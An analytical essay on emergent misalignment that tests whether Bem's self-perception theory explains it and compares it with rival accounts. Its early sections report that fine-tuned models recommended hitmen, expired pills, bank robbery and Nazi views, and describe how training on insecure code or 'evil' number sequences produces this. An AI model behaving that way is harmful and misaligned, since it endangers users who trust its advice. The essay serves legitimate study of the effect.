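# Self-Perception Theory and Emergent Misalignment: What the Explanation Predicts and How to Test It

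## Emergent misalignment and the psychology used to explain it

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies routinely use it to adapt a general model to a particular job, and they expect the model's behaviour elsewhere to stay largely unchanged. In early 2025, researchers at several institutions, including Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found that models fine-tuned to write unsafe computer code also began to recommend murder and praise Nazi ideology in conversations unrelated to code.

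One of several explanations for emergent misalignment comes from social psychology. Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behavior. Applied to a language model, this means that training on bad conduct gives the model evidence about its own character, and the model then behaves in keeping with that character in other situations. The explanation fits the main result well, but it was proposed after the result was known, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

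### The basic result

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant writes one that also opens the file's permissions to every user of the machine. The requests never mention security, and the replies contain no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks not used in training, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

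The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In one, a user is bored; in others, a user wants to make money quickly or has had enough of her husband. Another asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The fine-tuned model suggested that the bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills and that the unhappy wife hire a hitman.

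The 20% figure comes from a selected set of questions. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. The rate also depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker recent models and a rate of about 50% in the later, more capable GPT-4.1. So the typical fine-tuned model gives decent answers to most questions and vicious answers to some, and it usually still refuses when a user openly asks for something harmful.

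Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. The same team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its continuations often included 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the roughly 15,000 sequences. That model also became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions matched the format of the training data. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

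Three comparisons first pointed towards psychology. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the content of the examples could not be the whole cause, and suggested that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning mattered. Perceived intent is the intent an observer reads into an action. Social psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1950s as part of attribution theory, which concerns how people attribute behaviour to a person's character or to the situation.

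### Bem's theory and Kelley's principle

Bem set out self-perception theory in a 1967 article in *Psychological Review*. He offered it as another explanation for experimental results that psychologists had attributed to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that is said to lead people to change their attitudes when their attitudes and behaviour conflict. Bem thought the results could be explained without this discomfort. In his example, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he supposes so, since he is always eating it. The man's wife could give the same answer based on the same evidence.

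In self-perception theory, the circumstances of a behaviour matter as much as the behaviour itself. In 1967, Bem borrowed the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's distinction between remarks people make because of how things are and remarks they make to get something. Listeners believe a remark less if they can see what the speaker stands to gain from it, and Bem argued that speakers treat their own remarks the same way.

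In his longer 1972 statement of the theory, Bem reduced it to two propositions. The first is that people come to know their attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that, to the extent that internal cues are weak, ambiguous or uninterpretable, a person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". The second proposition limits the role of self-perception to cases where internal evidence is poor. Someone with a severe toothache, for example, does not need to notice their hand on their jaw to know they are in pain. By writing "partly", Bem left open how much people rely on self-perception in any given case.

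Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, gave a rule for taking circumstances into account. Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, quotes it from a 1973 article, which says that a given cause's role in an effect "is discounted if other causes are also present". Applied to character, discounting means inferring less about a person when the situation already explains their behaviour. For example, if a diner praises the soup while the cook is standing at the table, the other guests learn little about the soup from the praise.

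### From persons to models

For a language model, the behaviour is the text of the training answers, here the insecure code. The actor is the assistant, the character whose replies the model produces. The circumstances are the rest of the training example: the request, any reason the user gives for it, and any standing instruction. The attitude is a lasting disposition that would show in unrelated conversations, such as goodwill or ill will towards the user.

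This mapping is loose, first because in ordinary fine-tuning the model does not write the insecure code itself, whereas the man in Bem's example had eaten the bread. The training program presents a finished answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. An experiment by OpenAI partly answers this objection. The company trained its reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Misalignment also emerged when the grader rewarded wrong information or vulnerable code. The effect therefore does not depend on somebody else having written the bad answers, but the experiment does not show whether the model treats the answers as evidence about itself in either case.

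There is also no obvious moment at which the model looks back on what it did. If any inference occurs, it occurs as training adjusts the weights. The theory then becomes the claim that training changes the model *as if* it had observed its own behavior and drawn a conclusion. This is probably compatible with Bem's account, which did not require people to be aware of the inference. But the "as if" weakens the link with the human experiments, so the theory has to be judged by its predictions.

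Bem's condition that inner cues be weak or ambiguous is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4o had already been trained to be helpful and harmless, and it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, so its disposition does not look weak or ambiguous. On the other hand, OpenAI found stronger emergent misalignment in a version of o3-mini that had never learned to refuse harmful requests than in the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with no assistant training, and it gave more misaligned answers than the assistant-trained version when both were asked the questions inside a web-programming template. They advise caution about the size of that difference, because insecure code and misaligned opinions are hard to tell apart in such a template. Both comparisons are consistent with Bem's condition if assistant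 training supplies the inner cues, but nobody has established that it does.

A related difficulty comes from Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), who proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* that self-perception theory describes what happens when people act close to their existing attitudes, and dissonance theory what happens when they act against them. Sabotaging a user's software seems far from the attitudes of a harmless assistant, so on their account self-perception theory would not cover the central case of emergent misalignment. A defender could reply that a single careless line of code is only a small departure from those attitudes, but a small departure is also weak evidence of malice.

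### The theory as an inference

Stating the theory in terms of probability makes it easier to see what it commits anyone to. Suppose that the assistant has either a bad character or a good one. Then:

Posterior odds of a bad character = prior odds × P(behaviour | bad character, situation) ÷ P(behaviour | good character, situation)

The prior odds are the odds that the character is bad rather than good, before considering the behaviour. The vertical bar means "given", and the last two terms form the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the behaviour is from a bad character than from a good one in the same situation. The behaviour changes the odds only through this ratio.

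Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability of a bad character is 2%, so the prior odds are 2 to 98. A user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant writes one with a hidden flaw. Suppose a bad character would do this with probability 0.5 and a good one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 50, the posterior odds are 50 × 2/98, or about 1.02, and the probability of a bad character rises from 2% to about 50%.

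Now suppose the user asks for the flawed code and gives a good reason. A bad assistant supplies it with probability 0.95 and a good one with probability 0.9. The ratio drops to about 1.06, and the posterior probability that the assistant is bad is 2.1%, almost unchanged from the prior. The request makes the behaviour likely from either kind of assistant, so the behaviour barely distinguishes them. This is Kelley's discounting, and it follows from the calculation without a separate rule.

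The formula derives from work on how people infer writers' attitudes from their essays. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) expresses the probability of an attitude, given an essay and its circumstances, as the product of the prior, the likelihood, and a factor for how often the circumstances go together with the attitude. This third factor equals one if whoever assigns the essay topics ignores what the writers believe. In fine-tuning, engineers choose the examples without regard to the model's character, so it seems reasonable to leave the factor out there too. Leaving it out is less safe if the inference uses only the transcripts, because people who want malicious code may well ask assistants known for supplying it.

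Jennings concluded from this that an essay written under instruction carries no information about its author only if the instruction is equally compelling whatever the author believes. In the numerical version of the model, the expected position of an essay is a(1 − s) + ps, where a is the author's attitude, p the position requested and s the strength of the request, from 0 for none to 1 for irresistible. Suppose two authors with attitudes of −2 and +2 are both asked to argue for +2. With no pressure, their essays should lie four points apart. At a strength of 0.5, the expected positions are 0 and +2, so the gap has halved, but a reader can still learn something about the authors from it. The gap closes only at a strength of 1. Discounting therefore comes in degrees, which matters for the comparison with models. A theory that relies on discounting should include an estimate of how strong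 the situation was.

Evidence that is negligible in one example can add up over thousands of training examples. With the invented numbers above, a requested piece of insecure code has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. But if every example counts as independent evidence, the ratios multiply, and the probability of a bad character rises from 2% to about 50% after 72 examples. The actual training set had 6,000. The self-perception account can predict that training on requested code is harmless only if the ratio is exactly one, or if all the examples count as something close to a single observation, that this assistant does what such users ask. Either assumption is defensible, but neither comes from Bem.

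The formula also yields a degree of belief, whereas the experiments measure how often a model gives harmful answers. A model convinced of its own bad character might act on that belief in every answer or in only a fifth of them, the rate measured for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Predicting a rate requires a further rule that connects belief to behavior. Without one, the theory can at best predict which of two training sets will lead to more harmful answers.

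### The rivals, and two separate complaints

Four other accounts cover much of the same ground.

- **Persona selection:** a model learns many characters from the mass of text in its first training, or pretraining, and fine-tuning shifts which of them it plays, so that, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises the view, bad examples reinforce malicious traits that were already there.
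- **Lowered inhibitions:** fine-tuning weakens the restraint that safety training put in place, and harmful answers that the model could always have produced come through.
- **Overtraining:** the harm is a side effect of training too long on narrow material, past the point at which the model has learned the task.
- **Distance from the training data:** harm is frequent on questions that resemble the training examples and fades as the resemblance does.

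Persona selection closely resembles self-perception, but the two have different requirements. OpenAI recommends asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave elsewhere. Bem's subjects face nearly the same question about themselves: what must my attitude be, if I am willing to do this in this situation? Persona selection requires a stock of characters learned in pretraining and a training process that favours whichever character best fits the examples. Unlike Bem's account, it does not require the model to treat the behaviour as its own or to have weak inner cues.

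One objection to the self-perception account is that it may fit opposite outcomes. Suppose GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code but stayed pleasant otherwise. A supporter of the theory could have said that the model's firm prior disposition gave it strong inner cues. Or the supporter could have said that honest programmers write insecure code every day, which moves the likelihood ratio towards one. If these explanations would have seemed as natural as the current one, the actual result gives the theory little support. Researchers could avoid this problem by specifying the prior, the likelihoods and the strength of the inner cues before running the experiment.

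The second complaint is that rival theories may predict the same outcome, which would be a problem even if self-perception theory made completely fixed predictions. For example, the effect was stronger in the version of o3-mini without safety training. Self-perception theory can attribute this to weaker inner cues, but lowered inhibitions could also explain it, since there was less restraint to overcome, and so could persona selection, since the harmless character was less firmly established to begin with. A discriminating prediction, which one account makes and at least one named rival does not, helps address this problem.

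Psychologists looked for such predictions when they tried to decide between Bem's theory and cognitive dissonance theory. One proposed test, discussed by Greenwald (1975), was to remind people of their original attitude before measuring whether it had changed. Dissonance theory predicts that the reminder will increase attitude change by sharpening the conflict, whereas Bem's theory predicts that it will reduce the change by providing a clear inner cue. Greenwald doubted that such tests could settle the dispute, because each theory could explain results that the other had predicted.

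## Whether the theory could have explained the opposite result

One way to check whether self-perception theory fits opposite outcomes equally well is to invent other results of the insecure-code experiment and write down how a defender would have explained each. An explanation that follows from the theory as it stands counts against the theory more than one that needs an extra assumption, because a critic can object to the assumption.

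Three other outcomes seem worth testing the theory against. The fine-tuned model might have written insecure code but behaved well everywhere else. It might have become more careful than before in unrelated conversations. Or it might have become broadly harmful only when users in the training data had requested the insecure code, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

### Bad only at code

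If training on insecure code had not made the model broadly misaligned, a defender of the theory could have said that the model learned only that it writes insecure code. It had behaved well in every other kind of conversation, so it had no reason to conclude anything about its character. This explanation sounds at least as natural as the one given for the actual result, and attribution theory supports it.

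Kelley's 1967 covariation model describes how people infer the cause of a behaviour from what it varies with. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. Consensus is whether other people laugh at the same comedian, distinctiveness is whether John laughs at few other comedians, and consistency is whether he has laughed at this one before. If hardly anyone else laughs, and John always laughs at this comedian and at most others too, the cause seems to lie in John. If hardly anyone else laughs, and John always laughs at this comedian but at no others, the cause seems to lie in the combination of John and this comedian.

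McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the model on Yale undergraduates, who read 16 short reports of things other people had done. For each report, 64 students were also given information about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, while 23 were given none. When consensus and distinctiveness were low and consistency was high, students attributed the behaviour to the person 86% of the time, compared with 24% among the uninformed students. McArthur took a change from low to high distinctiveness to suggest "a more specific habit or attitude" towards the one thing the person had responded to. The students also rated, on a nine-point scale, how likely the person was to respond in the same way to something else. The average rating was 7.13 when distinctiveness was low and 3.84 when it was high.

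For the insecure-code model, consensus is low, since few assistants sabotage a user's files unprompted, and consistency is high, since all 6,000 examples contain a flaw. The inference therefore depends on distinctiveness, and Bem's two propositions do not specify which evidence counts towards it. If the model's earlier training counts, the assistant misbehaves only with code, so distinctiveness is high and the inference should stay narrow. If only the fine-tuning examples count, there is no information about distinctiveness, because all of them are about code. McArthur's students who were given no such information attributed the response to the person slightly more often than to the thing the person responded to (24% against 18%), which would favour a broad inference.

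The covariation model can also lead to a circular explanation. McArthur called the effect of distinctiveness on expected spread "relatively trivial", because a student who knows that John laughs at no other comedian has nearly been told whether he will laugh at the next one. Similarly, if the test shows that a language model misbehaves only with code, a defender of the theory who cites this to explain why the misbehaviour did not spread is only restating the result. Distinctiveness can explain the result only if it is established from the language model's behaviour before the test.

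Psychologists had derived something like the narrow outcome from self-perception theory before anyone reported emergent misalignment. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) drew on earlier work to predict that good conduct should carry over only within a single domain. People who infer from their recycling that they are environmentalists should make other green choices, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to steal less. Writing insecure code and advising someone to hire a hitman are at least as far apart as recycling and stealing. The data did not support the prediction, since sharing a domain made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for other features of the studies. Still, a defender of the theory could have used this published reading to explain the narrow outcome without adding any new assumption.

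### More careful elsewhere

The defender could have explained the second outcome by saying that the model recognised the harm it had done and tried to make up for it. Psychologists call this moral cleansing, or moral compensation. Its counterpart, behaving worse after a good deed, is moral licensing.

Ferguson and colleagues pooled experiments in which people performed, recalled or imagined a good or bad act and then had a chance to act again. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The analysis of bad first acts covered 132 effects and 14,443 participants. In studies that measured good deeds, people who started with a bad act did more good afterwards than a comparison group (g = 0.27). No condition showed a reliable tendency to follow one bad act with another.

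That last finding is awkward for the self-perception account because repeating bad conduct is the closest human counterpart to emergent misalignment. Someone who knew only this literature would probably have predicted that the model would make amends or not change.

The results for good first acts are more mixed. Across 217 effects and 31,242 participants, the average effect was close to zero (0.04), but it combines two opposite patterns. People cheated or otherwise misbehaved more after a good act (g = 0.25), which is licensing. In foot-in-the-door studies, where people agree to a small request for help and then receive a larger one, they tended to keep helping (effect of 0.44).

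The evidence for licensing is weaker than these figures suggest, because journals tend to publish positive results and not null ones. Two earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.31 and 0.32, but a later reanalysis found that it might be no different from zero. Ferguson and colleagues applied two corrections of their own and got −0.04 and 0.004. The foot-in-the-door effect was still 0.47 after one of the corrections. The figure of 0.27 for moral cleansing comes from the same kind of research, so it is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

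Licensing may also have little to do with how people see themselves. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, found an effect of 0.65 when other people observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. Correcting for publication bias lowered these estimates to 0.51 and about zero. The estimate for observed participants rests on only 11 effects. If it is right, people license themselves mainly because others have seen them do good, which a theory about private self-inference does not cover.

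Some of this evidence is weak, but it gives a defender of the theory many conditions that could explain either result. Mullen and Monin, in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), sorted the conditions said to separate consistency from licensing under five themes. They concluded that people repeat good conduct when they think abstractly about how it connects to their values, and license themselves when they think concretely about what they did. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists further conditions, such as good deeds that are recent or require no sacrifice for licensing, and ones that are distant or require sacrifice for consistency, and calls the question "not well-understood". Anyone who extended these conditions to bad conduct could argue that writing insecure code requires no sacrifice from a model, or that it requires a large one because it breaks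 with everything the model learned before. Ferguson and colleagues tested one broad scheme of this kind, which contrasts a focus on the act with a focus on the person's identity, and found that it did not predict which pattern appeared.

However, the more careful model does not follow from Bem's theory, which describes how people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. To make amends, a person also needs a standard they want to meet and a motive to return to it after falling short. The "moral credits" account of licensing includes both. On this account, people have a level of moral self-regard at which they feel comfortable, and a good deed that lifts them above it leaves room for a bad one. A defender of Bem's theory who used this account to explain a more careful model would be relying on a different theory.

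Explaining the actual result also requires an extra rule, though a more modest one. Neither of Bem's propositions covers whether people then act consistently with what they infer. Ferguson and colleagues add that people want to keep their self-perceptions stable. They also note that "moral credentials", another account of licensing, starts with a similar inference from good conduct to good character but predicts the opposite behaviour. The direction of the change therefore depends on what a person or a model does with the inference.

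### Changed only by requested code

In the third outcome, the model trained on unrequested flaws stays decent and the model trained on requested flaws turns harmful. A defender of the theory could have explained this by saying that an unrequested flaw, such as leaving a file's permissions open, can be an accident, whereas an assistant that writes a flaw on request knows what it is doing and could have refused.

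Human evidence gives this explanation some support. In their first analysis, Ferguson and colleagues found a reliable consistency effect only among people who had agreed to a request. They cite one study in which people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. People also tend to read attitudes into behaviour that somebody else ordered, as the essay experiments discussed later show.

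The probability formula can also produce the reversed pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad assistant supplies requested insecure code with probability 0.95 and a good one does so with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 19, and a 2% prior probability that the assistant is bad rises to about 28%. In the earlier example, the good assistant's probability was 0.9, and the posterior barely moved. How strongly supplying the requested code indicates a bad assistant therefore depends on how often a good assistant would comply.

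Either number is defensible for a bare request, but 0.05 is harder to defend for the educational control, the training set in which the user gives a legitimate purpose. A good assistant would presumably help somebody teach a security class, so Kelley's discounting applies and the theory should predict little change. If harm had appeared only in that condition, the theory could have explained it only by assuming that good assistants refuse teachers, and a critic could reasonably have rejected that assumption.

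The foot-in-the-door comparison also points to a different kind of change. People in those studies went on to grant larger, similar requests. The equivalent would be a model that complies more with harmful requests, rather than one that volunteers harm to a user who is bored.

### One probability and the size of the change

Changing one number in the original odds example is enough to produce the narrow outcome. In the table, the chance that a well-meaning assistant writes the hidden flaw rises from 0.01, while the prior (2%) and the chance that a bad assistant writes it (0.5) stay the same.

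| Chance that a good assistant writes the flaw | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bad character afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 5 | about 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% |

At 0.3, the broad change almost disappears, although the theory is the same in every row. There is a case for both 0.01 and 0.3. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code on these tasks, which favours a low figure, but well-meaning human programmers often write it, and a model learns what such people do from their code, so the figure could be higher.

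The table treats the whole training set as one observation. If each example counts separately, even a ratio of 1.67 raises the probability of a bad character above 50% after eight examples. That seems to restore the prediction of broad change, but a merely careless assistant would also write flaw after flaw. Suppose careless and malicious assistants are equally likely at the start, and the careless one writes the flaw with probability 0.9 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. Ten examples then favour carelessness over malice by about 357 to 1. A model that drew this conclusion ought to give wrong sums and poor recipes without expressing any wish to harm people.

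### The choices left open

Much of the theory's freedom to explain either result comes from choices that Bem never had to make. A person has one body and one history, so for people these choices are mostly obvious. For a language model, the "self" might be the whole network, the assistant character in all its conversations, or the assistant only when it is writing code. Choosing the coding assistant implies, almost by definition, that misalignment learned from code will stay within coding. The training examples could even be evidence about somebody else, such as the company that selected them.

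The description of the behaviour matters just as much. The same line of code can be described as leaving a file's permissions open, falling below professional standards, or betraying a user who trusted the assistant. Generalising from these descriptions leads to more bad permissions, general sloppiness and malice, respectively. The *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the insecure-code paper includes a description written to fit known results. Betley and colleagues told the referees that every dataset known to cause the effect paired innocuous requests with harmful answers, "or responses with negative associations". The quoted phrase covers the number sequences, which harm nobody.

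A defender of the theory must also decide what counts as an outside cause. The user's request and a standing instruction to the model are obvious candidates. Training is also a very strong outside cause, since it adjusts the model until the model produces the required answer. If training counts, the model should discount everything it learns to do in fine-tuning, and emergent misalignment should never occur. The defender therefore has to exclude training, and needs a reason that does not depend on the result.

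The remaining factor is the prior probability of a bad character. If it is 0.01% instead of 2%, one observation with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability only to about 0.5%, while three such independent observations raise it to about 93%. If the prior is exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but that test cannot distinguish between these priors.

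### Two referees and hindsight

Specialists who knew the result also disagreed about how surprising it was. The first referee called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising" because the two look so different on the surface. The referee also noted that the effect was absent when the insecure code had been requested, and took this as evidence that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motives behind an output and strengthens them. That explanation is close to the self-perception account, yet the referee still found the result very surprising.

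In the first round, the second referee called the observations "original", though of doubtful significance, and complained that the paper did not explain them satisfactorily. But in the next round, the referee called the effect "readily explicable" from two earlier lines of work. One had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training might remove refusal everywhere. The other concerned goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that fits its training and pursues it in new settings where it is inappropriate.

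This looks like hindsight bias. The second referee mentioned the refusal work in the first report, but only to ask what happens to a model's internal activity under emergent misalignment. However, a result can be original and still follow from earlier findings, and someone may not see the connection at first.

The refusal explanation also fits the experiments poorly. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to harmless requests. Their control models, which had learned to stop refusing, did not show the effect. They also argued against goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful answers were too varied to suggest a single aim. This argument is weaker, since they conceded that the exact relationship between goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment was "very unclear".

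Two referees are too few to show what the field expected, but the exchange shows how easily an expert can explain a known result and overlook a control condition that counts against the explanation. The self-perception account does fit the main controls, which is some evidence for it, although its defenders also knew about those controls.

### Fixing the choices beforehand

A defender of self-perception theory can reply that most theories in psychology need further assumptions before they make specific predictions, and that researchers can write those assumptions down before they collect data. They could define the self as the assistant in all its conversations, and the behaviour as giving a user flawed work without saying so. They could count only causes visible in the training example, which excludes the training process. They could state a prior and a rule for combining examples, and take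 the likelihoods from people who rate the transcripts without knowing how the model behaved after training. Finally, they could specify that becoming more convinced of its own bad character never makes a model behave better.

With these commitments, the theory could not explain the more careful model whatever the raters thought, because inferring a bad character could not improve the model's conduct. If the raters judged unrequested flaws to be much more likely from a bad assistant than from a good or careless one, the theory could not explain the narrow outcome either, unless the stated prior was too small for the evidence to overcome. If they also judged that a good assistant would readily supply the code for a class, the theory could not explain harm that appeared only after training on requested code. The commitments would still leave the size of the effect open.

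The defender takes a risk by agreeing to this, because raters might well see an unrequested security flaw as ordinary carelessness. The theory would then predict little or no malice after training on insecure code, and what Betley and colleagues found would count against it.

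## The one-dollar experiment, which rival theories explained equally well

A theory may predict the same result as a rival even if its assumptions are fixed in advance. Psychologists argued for decades about a 1959 experiment that both dissonance theory and Bem's theory could explain.

### The experiment

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) tested 71 male students from an introductory psychology course at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools onto a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The researchers chose these tasks to give every student a slightly negative opinion of the work.

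The experimenter then falsely told students that the study compared people who arrived with no expectations with people who had first heard that the tasks were fun. Students in the control group went straight on to a final interview. The experimenter told the others that the assistant who usually praised the tasks to the next participant could not come that day. He offered to pay the student either $1 or $20 to do it instead and to be on call in future. The "next participant" was an undergraduate who worked for the researchers. When the student praised the tasks, the undergraduate replied that a friend had found them boring, and most students assured her that the tasks were very interesting.

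The interviewer did not know which group a student belonged to, and the interview appeared to be part of the psychology department's survey of its experiments. On a scale from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable), the average rating was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 in the control group. The $1 group's average was reliably higher than the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Willingness to take part in a similar experiment followed the same order (1.20, −0.25 and −0.62), though chance could more easily explain those differences.

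These averages cover 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 more, seven of them from the $1 group. Five suspected the real purpose, three refused the job, two told the woman they had been hired to call a boring experiment fun, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later. The two who told her and the one who demanded her number were all in the $1 group. Students who resisted the lie may have disliked the tasks most, so leaving these three out could have raised the $1 average. But even if all three had given the lowest possible rating, the average would have been 0.52, still above the other two groups.

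### Discomfort or inference

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicted this result. A student who thinks the tasks were dull and knows he called them fun holds two conflicting thoughts. The money gives him a reason for having said it, which reduces the conflict. Festinger and Carlsmith described the total dissonance as a function of D ÷ (D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that conflict with what the student said and C for those that support it. To use invented weights, if D is 4 and C is 1 for a $1 payment and 6 for a $20 payment, the ratio is 0.8 for $1 and 0.4 for $20. The student cannot take back the lie, but he can decide that the tasks were not so dull, and he has a stronger motive to do so if he was paid only a dollar. The theory therefore predicts the most attitude change when the payment is just large enough to get the student to lie.

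The $1 students might instead have worked harder at the lie and talked themselves into believing it. The researchers had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know how much each student was paid scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the tasks. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so extra effort by the $1 students cannot explain the result.

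Bem explained the same ratings by discounting. A student paid $20 can attribute his praise to the money, as a listener would, but praise given for only $1 is better evidence that he enjoyed himself.

The actual rates of agreement complicate this explanation. The control group found the tasks slightly dull, yet only one of the 27 students offered a dollar refused the job, compared with two of the 24 offered $20. A bored student would tell the lie for a dollar almost as readily as one who had enjoyed himself, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and telling the lie is weak evidence of enjoyment. Bem's explanation works only if students underestimate how easily anyone would agree. They may well do so, but then the theory depends on the likelihoods people believe in, which can be far from the true ones. The same would presumably hold for a language model.

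### Observers who told no lie

Bem supported his explanation with what he called interpersonal simulations. He gave observers a description of a participant in one of the three groups and asked them to estimate the participant's attitude. They thought he had enjoyed the tasks more if he was paid $1 than if he was paid $20, which matched the real students' own reports. The observers had not lied and had no discomfort to relieve, so knowing the facts of the situation was enough to produce the pattern.

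This shows that participants could have reached their ratings by inference, but it is weak evidence that they did. A neighbour can look at the clock and predict that a man will eat lunch at noon, even though the man eats because he is hungry.

Later observer studies had mixed results. Calder, Ross and Insko (1973), in *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, paired each participant with an observer who watched him do a dull task and then praise it insincerely. Payment affected the observers' estimates in much the same way as it affected the participants' own ratings. But observers thought the participants who were free to decline to praise the task had enjoyed it least. Attribution theories imply the opposite, since free choice removes one outside explanation for the praise. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers' judgements also depend on whether they concentrate on the person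 or on the situation, which complicates any test that relies on people's ratings of training transcripts.

### Tests that were meant to decide

In the early 1970s, two teams ran versions of the reminder test described earlier, in which dissonance theory predicts more attitude change and Bem's theory less. In both experiments, students chose to write an essay against student control of the university curriculum. Snyder and Ebbesen asked some of them to organise their thoughts on the issue before they knew which side to argue. Once the essays were finished, Ross and Shulman reminded some of their students of the views they had stated a week earlier. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted Bem's theory better, while Ross and Shulman's fitted dissonance theory.

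The difference in timing may explain the conflict, but in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, Greenwald (1975) focused more on the predictions than on the data, and showed how each theory could have made the other's prediction. Dissonance theorists already held that people resist changing attitudes they are committed to. A reminder could strengthen that commitment, so the original attitude would change less.

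Greenwald reversed Bem's prediction with the example of a priest, known for opposing abortion legislation, who carries a placard in favour of abortion at a demonstration. An observer might well infer that the priest supports abortion more strongly than another demonstrator with the same placard does, because the priest is acting against his known position. Similarly, a student who has just been reminded of his old view could treat having written against it as stronger evidence of what he now believes.

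Greenwald traced the problem to how researchers interpret a failed prediction. They can conclude that the theory is wrong, which he called conceptual disconfirmation, or that the procedure did not create the conditions the theory requires, which he called operational disconfirmation. Supporters of both theories could always choose the second. Bem had written that a mismatch between observers and participants would not count against his theory, because the observers might have lacked cues that the participants had. Dissonance theorists could say that people had relieved their discomfort in some way other than changing their attitude. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) lists many such ways, including trivialising the matter, denying responsibility and forgetting about it.

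Greenwald therefore thought that no experiment on people's attitudes and beliefs could force either side to give up its theory. In the same article, he made an exception for physiological and other non-cognitive effects, where he thought dissonance theory might be refutable. Greenwald and Ronis (1981), in *On the Conceptual Disconfirmation of Theories*, later responded to critics by revising his distinction between two kinds of disconfirmation, treating them as alternative conclusions that a researcher can draw from any failed prediction.

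### A pill with no real effect

Dissonance theory requires people to feel uncomfortable, whereas Bem's theory does not. Testing for discomfort could therefore distinguish the two theories, which tests of attitude change had failed to do. Psychologists could also interfere with the discomfort, because people can mistake the source of a feeling. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a well-known example: men who had just crossed an unnerving suspension bridge were more likely to telephone the woman who had interviewed them. The experimenters concluded that the men had mistaken their arousal from the bridge for attraction.

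Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, gave 77 male first-year students a pill in what seemed to be a separate experiment. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own views, with either high or low choice about doing so.

Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those with more choice shifted further towards the position in their essay, as usual. This difference almost disappeared when students expected the pill to make them tense, and grew when they expected it to relax them. Dissonance theory explains all three results. A student who feels uneasy after writing the essay can blame a pill that is supposed to cause tension, so he has no reason to change his mind. If he feels uneasy despite a pill that is supposed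 to relax him, he concludes that the essay upset him badly and has more reason to change his mind.

Bem's theory gives no obvious reason for the pill to matter, because its supposed side effects are not evidence of why the student wrote the essay. A defender could reply that people infer their attitudes partly from internal cues such as tension, but would then have to explain why writing the essay made anyone tense, and the natural answer is dissonance. The design borrowed from attribution theory, since students discounted the essay as a cause of their unease when they could attribute it to the pill. They seem to have drawn inferences about their feelings much as Bem said they did about their attitudes, but they had to have a feeling to explain.

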